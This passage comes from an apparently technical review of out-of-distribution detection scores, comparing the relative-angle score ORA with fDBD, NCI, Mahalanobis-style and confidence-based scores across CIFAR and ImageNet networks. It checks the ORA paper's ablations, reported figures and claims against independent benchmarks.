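Demirel and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they see distance from the mean as a nuisance that can reflect a picture's overall brightness or contrast. But Abrahao's measurements on a CIFAR-10 network suggest that this distance can also carry information. If the mean lies on every boundary, ORA cannot use that information. Two features in the same direction from the mean get the same score, even if one is at a normal distance and the other is much too close.

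When the mean lies off the boundary, increasing a feature's distance from the mean can raise or lower the angle. With the mean at (1, 0), doubling the distance from the mean to the feature (3, 1) moves the feature to (5, 2) and lowers θ from 108.4° to 90°. With the mean at (−1, 0), the same doubling moves the feature to (7, 2) and raises θ from 31.0° to 49.4°. Whether a feature farther from the mean looks more or less familiar therefore depends on which side of the boundary the mean is on.

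## Which parts of the relative-angle score do the work

ORA differs from fDBD in two main ways. It replaces the ratio sin θ / sin α with the angle θ, and it takes the largest value over the classes instead of the average. Demirel and colleagues credit their improvement over fDBD to removing sin α, but their ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, suggest that nearly all of the improvement comes from taking the largest value.

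### The largest angle and the average angle

The ablations use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, both with supervised contrastive learning (SCL). The table gives percentages averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 11.85 | 97.60 | 32.78 | 92.86 |
| Average angle | 11.84 | 97.59 | 32.76 | 92.87 |
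| Largest angle (ORA) | 10.97 | 97.67 | 25.04 | 94.26 |
| Smallest angle | 32.02 | 95.23 | 79.15 | 81.38 |

The average angle leaves out sin α but otherwise works much like fDBD, and the two perform almost identically. On ImageNet, ORA's FPR95 is 7.74 points lower than fDBD's. Switching from the ratio to the angle accounts for 0.02 of those points, and switching from the average to the maximum accounts for the other 7.72. On CIFAR-10, the split is 0.01 and 0.87. (Liu and Qin print an average of 37.79% for fDBD on this ResNet-50, but their figures for the four datasets average 32.79%, so the smaller gap is the right one.)

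The smallest angle does badly because the nearest boundary usually belongs to a class that resembles the predicted one. ImageNet has many pairs of similar classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and CIFAR-10 has few. That would explain why the smallest angle loses so much more on ImageNet.

The size of ORA's ImageNet gain depends partly on questionable test images. FPR95 fell by 10.5 points on SUN and 9.1 on Places, but by only 5.0 on iNaturalist and 6.4 on Textures. Many Places images show ImageNet classes, so some of the extra rejections there are probably mistakes. On iNaturalist and Textures alone, the average gain is 5.7 points.

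Demirel and colleagues say the largest angle works because it captures the model's confidence about the least likely class. They don't explain why that should be more informative than an average over all classes. One possible reason involves the part of a feature outside the subspace spanned by the class weight vectors. Suppose a fully collapsed network has four classes, weight vectors of length one, and logits of zero at the ID mean, and suppose two images have features at a distance of 10 from that mean.

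| Logits | Smallest angle | Average angle | Largest angle | fDBD | Share of squared distance inside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −2, −2, −2) | 29.3° | 29.3° | 29.3° | 0.49 | 36% |
| (6, 2, −2, −6) | 14.2° | 30.3° | 47.3° | 0.49 | 60% |

fDBD gives both images the same score, and the average angle barely separates them. The largest angle is much higher for the second image, whose feature lies mostly inside the subspace. As Kim and Yoon found, this share tends to be higher for ID images than for OOD images. The maximum may therefore pick up a real difference that the average misses, but this is a conjecture.

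### The case against sin α

Demirel and colleagues support their explanation with histograms. The values of sin α look much the same for CIFAR-10 images as for Textures, and for ImageNet images as for iNaturalist and SUN. In the ImageNet comparisons, sin θ separates ImageNet images from those in the other two datasets, and Demirel and colleagues judge that it does so better than the ratio sin θ / sin α.

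An appendix to the ORA paper describes a progression from raw boundary distance to fDBD to ORA. fDBD divides that distance by r, the feature's distance to the ID mean, and ORA also drops sin α. According to the appendix, each step removes a quantity that varies between images but doesn't help identify which ones are OOD.

The histograms are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a quantity that is useless alone can still improve a score. For example, Liu and Qin found that the distance r was a poor score by itself, yet dividing the boundary distance by it lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 59.9% to about 51%. Also, if sin α is nearly the same for all images, it can't add much noise, so removing it should make little difference, which fits the ablation with the average angle.

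Demirel and colleagues cite FPR95 and AUROC figures alongside the histograms to compare ORA with fDBD. Those two scores also differ in whether they take a maximum or an average, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sin α.

The ORA paper could have made a better argument for removing sin α. Each image has a separate α for every boundary. Averaging over 999 boundaries smooths out random variation in sin α, but taking the maximum does not. A boundary with an unusually small sin α could produce the largest ratio even if its angle θ were modest. Removing sin α might then matter only for a score that takes the maximum. Testing fDBD with a maximum would settle this, and the table shows where that experiment fits. Each cell gives the FPR95 on ImageNet, then on CIFAR-10.

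| Quantity for each boundary | Average over classes | Largest over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, sin θ / sin α | 32.78 / 11.85 (fDBD) | Not reported |
| Angle, θ | 32.76 / 11.84 | 25.04 / 10.97 (ORA) |

If the missing ImageNet figure were about 25%, sin α would be irrelevant and the whole gain would come from taking the maximum. If it were about 33%, taking the maximum would help only after sin α was removed, and Demirel and colleagues would be largely right. The experiment would need little extra computation, since fDBD already computes every ratio before averaging them.

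Neither Demirel and colleagues nor Liu and Qin report how well the most distant boundary works alone. The closest result is Liu and Qin's finding that fDBD improves as the average takes in more distant boundaries, but their average always included the nearest ones. Until somebody tests the most distant boundary alone, the maximum is the most likely explanation for the gain, at least on these two networks.

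### The gain on other networks

The ablation covers only networks with contrastive training. For other networks, Demirel and colleagues compare ORA with fDBD but do not report the average angle, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

| Network | Training images | fDBD FPR95 | ORA FPR95 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SCL | ImageNet | 32.78 | 25.04 | 7.74 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 58.24 | 50.68 | 7.56 |
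| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 51.35 | 44.58 | 6.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 41.55 | 39.92 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-18, SCL | CIFAR-10 | 11.85 | 10.97 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 31.09 | 30.86 | 0.23 |

ORA can beat fDBD by a large margin without contrastive training, as it does on MobileNetV2, a small network for devices with limited computing power. Its gain is much smaller on the vision transformer, and the two scores perform almost equally well on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

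ORA's result on the ordinary ResNet-50 is uncertain, because the ORA paper gives its average FPR95 as 43.63%, 44.58% and 49.32% in different tables. In the table with 49.32%, ORA is only 1.9 points better than fDBD (51.19%), and fDBD has the slightly higher AUROC (89.26% against 89.15%). A different set of trained weights might explain the discrepancy, but fDBD's FPR95 hardly changes between the tables, which makes that less likely.

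### Where to measure the angle

Demirel and colleagues also varied the point from which ORA measures its angles. They tried the mean of the predicted class, the mean of whichever other class defines the boundary, and points built by taking the minimum, median or maximum of each feature entry over the ID data. The table gives the results on the two SCL networks.

| Reference point | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet FPR95 |
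|---|---|---|
| ID mean | 10.97 | 25.04 |
| Mean of the predicted class | 12.42 | 43.02 |
| Mean of the other class at each boundary | 13.26 | 28.29 |
| Minimum of each entry | 13.85 | 44.43 |
| Median of each entry | 11.02 | 34.04 |
| Maximum of each entry | 13.18 | 32.07 |

Using the minimum of each feature as the reference point approximates measuring the angle at the origin, because ResNet-50's features are never negative and, over many images, nearly every one probably falls to about zero at least once. Moving the reference point from the minimum to the ID mean lowers FPR95 on ImageNet by 19 points. This is much stronger support for measuring at the ID mean than the argument that the origin is arbitrary.

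The predicted class's mean also works badly on ImageNet. Demirel and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards that class, which makes the angles for different classes hard to compare. Geometrically, the direction from this mean to an ID feature may also be unstable, because the two points may be so close that a slight movement of either one completely changes the direction between them.

In the small network for cats, dogs and horses, two similar cats have features (3.2, 0) and (2.8, 0). Their ORA scores are 82.1° and 83.8° when measured from the ID mean, (0.5, 0), but 160.1° and 41.2° when measured from the average cat feature, (3, 0). Real features have many more entries and usually lie further from their class means, so their scores should be less unstable. On CIFAR-10, using the predicted class's mean instead of the ID mean raised FPR95 by only 1.5 points.

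A class mean can work well as a reference point if it stays the same for every image. Demirel and colleagues tested five of ImageNet's 1,000 class means this way, and FPR95 ranged from 24.75% for class 1,000 to 31.48% for class 500. The class 1,000 mean has a slightly lower FPR95 than the ID mean and the same AUROC, 94.26%, although they conclude that the ID mean consistently does better than the alternatives. The class 1,000 mean does better than the ID mean on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but worse on Textures, where its FPR95 is 19.31%, compared with 15.39% for the ID mean. The other four class means also do worse than the ID mean on Textures.

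An engineer would need OOD images to discover that the mean of class 1,000 works well, so this result doesn't make it a better choice in practice. The result does suggest that a fixed point somewhere among the training features provides much of the benefit, and that the exact centre is a safe choice but not an ideal one. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten class means had a higher FPR95 than the ID mean, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

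Adding the scores from the five ImageNet class means gave 26.67%, no improvement on the ID mean. Demirel and colleagues suggest a weighted combination instead, perhaps with more weight on classes with higher accuracy. Their results offer little support for weighting by accuracy, because the classifier is right on 60% of the images in both class 1,000, the best reference point, and class 500, the worst.

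### How much contrastive training contributes

Contrastive training lowers ORA's FPR95 far more than the switch from fDBD to ORA does. It helps other scores that use features as well.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, SCL | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, SCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 33.66 | 13.35 | 53.97 | 38.47 |
| fDBD | 31.09 | 11.85 | 51.19 | 32.78 |
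| ORA | 30.86 | 10.97 | 49.32 | 25.04 |

On CIFAR-10, all three scores improve by 19 to 20 points. On the ordinary networks, the three scores are within five points of one another.

These differences do not measure the effect of the loss alone. Liu and Qin, whose SCL networks Demirel and colleagues reuse, trained the CIFAR-10 network for 500 passes through the data with SCL but only 100 with ordinary training. They trained the ImageNet network for 700 passes with SCL. Longer training may bring features closer to neural collapse regardless of the loss. Classification accuracy hardly differed. On CIFAR-10 it was 94.64% with SCL and 94.21% without it, and on ImageNet it was 77.30% with SCL and 76.65% without it.

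The difference in training also inflates some of ORA's reported advantages. Demirel and colleagues say that ORA lowers FPR95 by up to 49.81 points on CIFAR-10 and 41.91 on ImageNet compared with confidence-based scores, but both figures compare ORA on an SCL network with MSP on an ordinary one. When both scores use the ordinary network, the differences are 29.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.6 on ImageNet (23.3 with the lowest of the three ResNet-50 figures). These differences are still large, but roughly half of the reported ImageNet advantage comes from the network.

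Contrastive training helps much less on near-OOD images. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an SCL one lowered ORA's FPR95 from 68.31% to 54.39% on NINCO and from 85.65% to 79.09% on SSB-hard, but raised its AUROC by only 0.6 points on NINCO and 0.2 on SSB-hard. With the SCL network, ORA ranks ID images above near-OOD images only slightly more often, and the improvement is mainly at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

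### Adding activation clipping

ReAct, ASH and SCALE clip or rescale the feature, so an engineer can apply them before computing ORA. On the SCL ResNet-50, ReAct lowered ORA's average FPR95 from 25.04% to 20.36%, SCALE lowered it to 23.34%, and ASH to 23.47%. The ORA paper reports an average AUROC of 96.29% for the combination with ReAct, but the figures for the four datasets average 95.29%. On CIFAR-10, ReAct lowered FPR95 from 10.97% to 10.04%.

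About 90% of ReAct's ImageNet gain comes from SUN and Places. The gains on iNaturalist and Textures were 1.1 and 0.7 points. On Places, FPR95 fell to 33.33%, but if the survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues is representative, a perfect detector would accept about 57% of the Places images as in-distribution.

Demirel and colleagues also compare ORA with ReAct as a rival method and report that ORA's FPR95 on ImageNet is 6.39 points lower. Their ReAct figure, 31.43%, matches Liu and Qin's result on every dataset, and Liu and Qin measured it with the Energy score on an ordinary ResNet-50. ORA without clipping has an FPR95 of at least 43.63% on an ordinary ResNet-50, so ReAct with Energy would be at least 12 points lower on similar networks.

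A confidence-based score can match ORA's best single-network FPR95 of 20.36% without contrastive training. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Liu and Qin reported an FPR95 of 20.02% for Energy with SCALE and 20.85% for fDBD with SCALE. However, Hassan and colleagues found that SCALE fails badly on some other networks.

Adding clipping to ORA also introduces a threshold that has to be chosen, while ORA alone has nothing to tune. For ASH, Demirel and colleagues set the threshold at the 35th percentile, while Liu and Qin used the 90th.

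### Summing the scores of three networks

Demirel and colleagues added the ORA scores from an ordinary ResNet-50, an SCL ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 without rescaling the scores, and tested the sum. Each network computes its angle from its own ID mean and predicted class. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORA, ordinary ResNet-50 | 34.88 | 54.30 | 61.79 | 27.34 | 44.58 |
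| ORA, SCL ResNet-50 | 12.27 | 31.80 | 40.71 | 15.39 | 25.04 |
| ORA, ViT-B/16 | 11.81 | 48.98 | 54.60 | 44.31 | 39.92 |
| Sum of the three ORA scores | 2.77 | 30.21 | 42.52 | 14.63 | 22.53 |
| Sum of three fDBD scores | 4.58 | 42.81 | 53.49 | 23.33 | 31.05 |

Summing the three networks' scores lowers the average FPR95 by 2.5 points compared with the best single network, and nearly all of that improvement comes from iNaturalist. Two of the networks were already good at detecting the plants in iNaturalist, and they evidently made different mistakes. The sum also raises the average AUROC from 94.26% to 96.41%, which is better than ORA with ReAct. But ORA with ReAct has a lower FPR95 and needs only one network instead of three.

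fDBD is scale-invariant, like ORA, and its sum has an FPR95 1.7 points lower than its best single network. The advantage of the ORA sum over the fDBD sum, 8.5 points, is close to the difference between the two scores on the SCL ResNet-50 alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ORA is especially suited to being summed. Nor does it show that scale invariance is necessary, because an engineer could standardise any score on ID images before adding it to others.

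### Boundaries defined by text

CLIP can classify images without a trained last layer. For each class, the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP turns it into a vector t. CLIP also turns the image into a vector z in the same space and picks the class whose caption vector has the largest dot product with z. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

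The caption vectors serve as class weight vectors, so ORA can use them directly. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is (t₁ − t₂)·z = 0. The ID mean is the average ID image vector. Rewording a caption moves the boundaries of that class and may change the score.

Demirel and colleagues tested ORA on a large version of CLIP, ViT-H/14, using ImageNet as the ID data. Zero-shot ORA had an average FPR95 of 25.85%, about the same as on the SCL ResNet-50. Fitting an ordinary linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors lowered it to 23.94%. But fDBD did slightly better than ORA in the zero-shot test, at 25.23%, so ORA's changes to fDBD didn't help there.

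Relative Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 22.57%, lower than ORA's in either setting. It does not use the captions and needs labelled training images to compute its class means, whereas zero-shot ORA needs only captions and the average of unlabelled ID images. ORA is therefore most useful with CLIP when there are no labelled images of the known classes, although fDBD needs no more data than ORA and did at least as well.

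## How angle, confidence and distance scores compare in measurements

Demirel and colleagues compared ORA with twelve other scores on nine ImageNet networks, and ORA had the lowest average FPR95. Lee and Kang later tested it on eleven ImageNet networks with a different mix of OOD images. ORA still beat MSP on ten of the eleven, but on average it did worse than distance-based scores that use the class means.

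### Nine ImageNet networks

The nine networks are two ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily and one with SCL, two versions each of ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT, and one EVA. ConvNeXt is convolutional, while Swin, DeiT and EVA are vision transformers. "Pretrained" marks versions trained first on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset. The table gives FPR95 in percent for nine of the thirteen scores, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. "Maha+" is the ORA paper's label, presumably for the Mahalanobis score on features scaled to length one. The last two rows are recalculated from the others.

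| Network | MSP | Energy | Relative Mahalanobis | R-Cos | P-Cos | fDBD | Maha+ | NECO | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 63.54 | 78.70 | 45.79 | 46.99 | 49.37 | 39.03 | 36.68 | 34.52 | 34.92 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 45.57 | 46.95 | 34.91 | 36.16 | 35.47 | 42.13 | 37.50 | 34.40 | 29.53 |
| Swin | 61.99 | 65.78 | 45.25 | 46.26 | 49.37 | 52.34 | 48.21 | 58.24 | 51.56 |
| Swin, pretrained | 46.20 | 42.33 | 39.40 | 35.66 | 33.94 | 38.92 | 42.67 | 36.49 | 35.13 |
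| DeiT | 57.48 | 70.05 | 52.51 | 47.63 | 61.62 | 55.98 | 54.18 | 58.49 | 54.16 |
| DeiT, pretrained | 57.45 | 55.56 | 39.37 | 38.49 | 39.11 | 46.69 | 38.68 | 52.61 | 37.76 |
| EVA | 43.75 | 43.40 | 27.45 | 27.94 | 27.68 | 36.10 | 31.11 | 36.05 | 33.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.95 | 58.41 | 83.29 | 59.51 | 45.53 | 51.19 | 49.67 | 56.62 | 43.63 |
| ResNet-50, SCL | 50.06 | 98.46 | 77.52 | 48.18 | 31.57 | 32.78 | 45.06 | 97.58 | 25.04 |
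| Average | 54.78 | 62.18 | 49.50 | 42.98 | 41.52 | 43.90 | 42.64 | 51.67 | 38.34 |
| Average without SCL | 55.37 | 57.65 | 46.00 | 42.33 | 42.76 | 45.30 | 42.34 | 45.93 | 40.01 |
| Average without either ResNet-50 | 53.71 | 57.54 | 40.67 | 39.88 | 42.37 | 44.46 | 41.29 | 44.40 | 39.49 |

ORA has a lower FPR95 than both MSP and fDBD on every network. Its lead over fDBD ranges from 0.8 points on Swin to 12.6 on the pretrained ConvNeXt.

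The paper's text overstates ORA's lead over the other scores. Demirel and colleagues write there, and in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, that ORA has the lowest FPR95 on five of the nine networks and ranks in the top three on all of them. In the table, ORA comes first on four networks, second on two, third on DeiT and fifth on Swin and EVA. NECO beats it by 0.4 points on ConvNeXt. Without NECO, ORA would come first on five networks, so the claim about five networks may date from before NECO's column was added, but this doesn't explain the two fifth places. On both Swin and EVA, the four scores ahead of ORA are relative Mahalanobis, R-Cos, P-Cos and Maha+, all of which use the class means.

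The average also depends heavily on the SCL network, where ORA has its best result and five other scores do worse than random guessing. MaxLogit, Energy, NNGuide, NCI and NECO each accept at least 96% of the OOD images there, while random guessing would accept 95%. All five depend on the overall size of the logits or features, which contrastive training probably leaves poorly controlled. Including this network raises each of their averages by about five points. Excluding it reduces ORA's lead over the next best score from 3.2 points to 2.3. Excluding both ResNet-50s leaves ORA and R-Cos almost tied.

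The choice of network often matters more than the choice among the leading scores. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered ORA's FPR95 by 16.4 points on both Swin and DeiT, and by 5.4 on ConvNeXt.

Elsewhere, the paper gives ORA's average on the ordinary ResNet-50 as both 44.58% and 49.32%. At 49.32%, ORA would come second to P-Cos on this network. Lee and Kang's measurements support the 44.58% figure. They found an FPR95 of 34.76% on iNaturalist and 27.38% on Textures for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 44.58% average includes almost the same values, 34.88% and 27.34%, while the 49.32% average includes 38.94% and 31.67%. The close match also suggests that Lee and Kang implemented ORA correctly.

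### ORA on near-OOD images

The images in SUN, Places, iNaturalist and Textures mostly look quite different from ImageNet's objects. Demirel and colleagues test the same nine networks on two near-OOD datasets, NINCO and SSB-hard, in an appendix. The table gives ORA's results in percent.

| Network | NINCO FPR95 | NINCO AUROC | SSB-hard FPR95 | SSB-hard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 48.04 | 89.17 | 70.90 | 75.47 |
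| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 45.54 | 90.56 | 68.82 | 77.13 |
| Swin | 66.91 | 84.00 | 81.28 | 73.95 |
| Swin, pretrained | 52.62 | 88.25 | 77.45 | 74.76 |
| DeiT | 71.76 | 78.47 | 83.07 | 69.38 |
| DeiT, pretrained | 60.07 | 86.40 | 80.40 | 72.40 |
| EVA | 46.61 | 88.15 | 67.86 | 75.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.31 | 85.89 | 85.65 | 71.17 |
| ResNet-50, SCL | 54.39 | 86.50 | 79.09 | 71.35 |

At its best, ORA accepts 45.5% of the NINCO images, none of which show an ImageNet class. Results on SSB-hard are harder to interpret, because even a perfect detector would accept about 40% of its images. The SCL network, which had the lowest FPR95 on the older suite, has the fifth lowest on each of these datasets.

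The appendix gives no figures for the other scores, so readers can't check how ORA compares. According to its text, on both datasets ORA was best on the ConvNeXt without pretraining. On NINCO, R-Cos was best on DeiT and ResNet-50, and Energy was best on the pretrained Swin. The main text calls ORA "on par with centroid-based methods", which use class means. But the appendix says these methods tend to have a clear advantage on near-OOD images, and Lee and Kang's results support this.

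### Lee and Kang's independent test

Lee and Kang ran ORA and ten other scores on the eleven ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures from their study of inflated results. They used OpenOOD's five OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100. They wrote their own code for every score and checked six against OpenOOD's published results on ResNet-50. Four of the six agreed to within 0.02 AUROC points on near-OOD data, and most were 0.1 to 0.7 points lower on far-OOD data.

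The comparison includes the researchers' own score, VarRatio, but they took some care not to favour it. For GEN, nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct, they chose the constant that worked best on the test images, which gives these scores an unfair advantage. The table marks these scores "tuned" and gives averages over networks, in percent.

| Score | ImageNet near AUROC | ImageNet far AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-100 near AUROC | CIFAR-100 far AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
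|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.17 | 85.24 | 61.47 | 78.06 | 74.95 | 82.05 |
| MaxLogit | 75.54 | 84.36 | 58.52 | 78.62 | 76.84 | 80.71 |
| Energy | 71.75 | 78.52 | 63.38 | 78.53 | 76.98 | 80.66 |
| GEN (tuned) | 79.89 | 90.09 | 53.14 | 78.94 | 77.19 | 80.63 |
| ReAct (tuned) | 75.74 | 86.49 | 58.24 | 77.81 | 78.66 | 79.32 |
| Nearest neighbours (tuned) | 76.05 | 89.66 | 57.42 | 78.00 | 80.05 | 75.85 |
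| ViM (tuned) | 76.86 | 91.20 | 52.12 | 75.35 | 81.27 | 75.43 |
| ORA | 76.74 | 91.34 | 55.03 | 78.37 | 78.18 | 79.04 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.93 | 92.28 | 46.22 | 75.38 | 81.23 | 73.33 |
| VarRatio | 81.98 | 93.82 | 41.83 | 76.54 | 82.84 | 72.76 |

On ImageNet's far-OOD data, ORA's AUROC is 6.1 points higher than MSP's. On near-OOD data it is 0.4 points lower on average, but the two datasets give opposite results. On NINCO, ORA beats MSP on ten of the eleven networks, with an average AUROC of 83.2% against 81.0%. On SSB-hard, MSP beats ORA on ten of the eleven, with an average of 73.4% against 70.3%. ORA's lead on NINCO is the better evidence because many SSB-hard images show ImageNet classes.

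Mahalanobis++ and VarRatio beat ORA on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. On far-OOD data, Mahalanobis++ leads ORA by only 0.9 points of AUROC, but the gap is larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, where FPR95 is 42.0% for ORA and 34.4% for Mahalanobis++. On near-OOD data, FPR95 is 74.6% for ORA and 64.0% for Mahalanobis++.

Unlike ORA, these two scores need labelled training images. Among scores that don't need labels, ORA has the highest far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, though ViM is 0.14 points behind and has a lower FPR95. GEN, which needs no training data, has a higher near-OOD AUROC than ORA, but part of its advantage may come from tuning on the test images.

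On CIFAR-100, confidence-based scores lead on near-OOD images and distance-based scores lead on far-OOD images. ORA ranks between the leaders of those two groups in both cases. Its average AUROC is higher than that of MSP on five of the six architectures, but higher than that of Mahalanobis++ only on MobileNetV2. None of the scores would be much use at the usual threshold, where even VarRatio accepts 73% of the OOD images.

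*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-18 networks. On far-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was 2.2 points higher than MSP's on CIFAR-10, 4.6 higher on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 higher on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On near-OOD data, it was 2.6 points higher on CIFAR-10, but 0.1 lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 lower on the ImageNet subset.

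### How much the network matters

An engineer usually has one network, so an average over eleven networks can be misleading. The next table gives each score's lowest and highest AUROC among Lee and Kang's ImageNet networks, with each network's AUROC averaged over the five OOD datasets. Every score did best on ConvNeXtV2-B, a newer version of ConvNeXt.

| Score | Lowest AUROC | Network with the lowest | Highest AUROC |
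|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.5% | ResNet-50 V2 | 89.4% |
| Energy | 52.5% | ResNet-50 V2 | 90.4% |
| GEN (tuned) | 80.7% | ResNet-18 | 92.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (tuned) | 69.2% | MobileNetV3-Large | 92.7% |
| ORA | 76.5% | ResNet-50 V2 | 91.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 72.0% | MobileNetV3-Large | 94.5% |
| VarRatio | 81.5% | MobileNetV3-Large | 94.6% |

ORA beats Mahalanobis++ on three of the eleven networks (ResNet-18, MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet-50 V1). It beats VarRatio only on MobileNetV3-Large, by 0.3 points. On ConvNeXtV2-B, where ORA gets its best result, it accepts 41.8% of the NINCO images, while Mahalanobis++ accepts 25.4%.

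ResNet-50 V1 and V2 have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained. ORA's AUROC falls from 87.4% on V1 to 76.5% on V2, slightly below MSP's 77.5% on V2, and its FPR95 rises from 52.7% to 76.9%. The AUROC of Mahalanobis++ instead rises from 84.9% to 87.6%. ORA's results on one ResNet-50 may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another that was trained differently.

### ORA beside fDBD and NCI on the same datasets

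Lee and Kang didn't test fDBD, NCI or a plain cosine score, so their results can't confirm that ORA improves on the scores most similar to it. Kim and Yoon tested fDBD and NCI on OpenOOD's ImageNet datasets, and Lee and Kang tested counterparts of two of their networks, a ResNet-50 and a Swin-B. For NCI, Kim and Yoon list results with and without a "filter". Their ResNet-50 results closely match those that Liu and Qin reported with and without the L1 norm, so the filter is probably the L1 norm. The table combines results from Lee and Kang and from Kim and Yoon, averaged over the five datasets and given in percent.

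| Score | Measured by | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | Swin-B AUROC | Swin-B FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORA | Lee and Kang | 87.35 | 52.65 | 84.99 | 60.52 |
| fDBD | Kim and Yoon | 86.22 | 57.77 | 84.44 | 61.85 |
| NCI without filter | Kim and Yoon | 84.54 | 61.25 | 84.39 | 61.70 |
| NCI with filter | Kim and Yoon | 88.17 | 45.54 | 84.44 | 61.56 |

ORA has a lower FPR95 than fDBD on both networks, by 5.1 points on ResNet-50 and 1.3 on Swin-B. Demirel and colleagues also found a larger gain on ResNet-50 than on Swin. But NCI with the filter is 7.1 points lower than ORA on ResNet-50, so adding a measure of feature length can help more there than switching to relative angles.

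Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because two groups measured the scores with different code. The ResNet-50s appear to be the same, since fDBD's AUROC on iNaturalist is 93.70% in both Kim and Yoon's results and one of Demirel and colleagues' tables. But Kim and Yoon report an average AUROC of 87.1% for Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50, while Lee and Kang report 84.9%.

### Why ORA leads in one test and not in the other

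Demirel and colleagues found that ORA had a lower FPR95 than Maha+ on seven of nine networks, but Lee and Kang found that it had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on only three of eleven. ORA also had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on only those three networks, so the choice of measure does not explain the difference between the two studies.

Lee and Kang's results probably differ from Demirel and colleagues' partly because the OOD images differ. On Lee and Kang's ConvNeXt-B, ORA and Mahalanobis++ are almost tied on the three far-OOD datasets, with average FPR95 of 41.8% and 41.5%, but Mahalanobis++ leads by 10.4 points on the two near-OOD datasets. Demirel and colleagues' nine-network average includes no near-OOD datasets, so it omits the kind of images on which Mahalanobis++ has its largest advantage on ConvNeXt-B.

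Half of that average comes from SUN and Places, which OpenOOD leaves out. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many Places images show ImageNet classes, which made the original Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP look smaller. Such images may likewise penalise Maha+ more than ORA, but nobody has measured their effect on ORA.

The results also depend on which networks are tested. In Demirel and colleagues' table, most of ORA's lead over R-Cos comes from two ResNet-50s. In Lee and Kang's test, ORA beats Mahalanobis++ on three networks, all of them convolutional and two of them ResNets. The two studies therefore agree on where ORA does comparatively well, although ResNet-50 V2 is a clear exception. None of Lee and Kang's eleven networks was trained contrastively, so their test did not cover the setting in which ORA had its lowest FPR95.

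### Neural collapse and the best family of scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a network. They tested 22 scores, including CTM, fDBD and NCI but not ORA, on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used two architectures: VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch with three training methods, and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. For each combination of architecture, training method, training dataset and group of OOD datasets, they used a statistical test on ranks to identify the scores that were indistinguishable from the best one.

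| Inputs to detect | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, MaxLogit | No consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, Energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM |

"Learned confidence" comes from an extra output that the network learns during training. PCA reconstruction error, like the residual in ViM, measures the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features. The kernel version first transforms the features nonlinearly.

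On VGG-13, confidence-based scores did best on images close to the training data, and scores based on angles or boundaries did best on more different images. In Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 results, the lead also passed from confidence-based scores as the images became more different, but to distance-based scores. Different scores led on the vision transformer, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect to neural collapse. One of their eight measures of collapse is the mismatch between the class weight vectors and the class means, measured from the ID mean, which is zero when they align perfectly. Averaged by training dataset, this mismatch was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformer.

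This fits the geometry of CTM, which relies on features gathering tightly around their class means. fDBD and NCI tended to do well where the class means differed more from the weight vectors. ORA may follow the same pattern because it uses the same boundaries and ID mean as fDBD, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't test it. Their evidence is also correlational. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70, but architecture or training method could affect both collapse and the rankings.

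They then tested whether the eight measures could help choose a score without any OOD images. They fitted a simple model on the VGG-13 networks and used it to recommend a shortlist of about eight scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. They measured how far the best score on each shortlist fell below the best of all 22. This gap was 55% smaller on near-OOD data and 80% smaller on far-OOD data than the gap from always using CTM, the strongest single choice.

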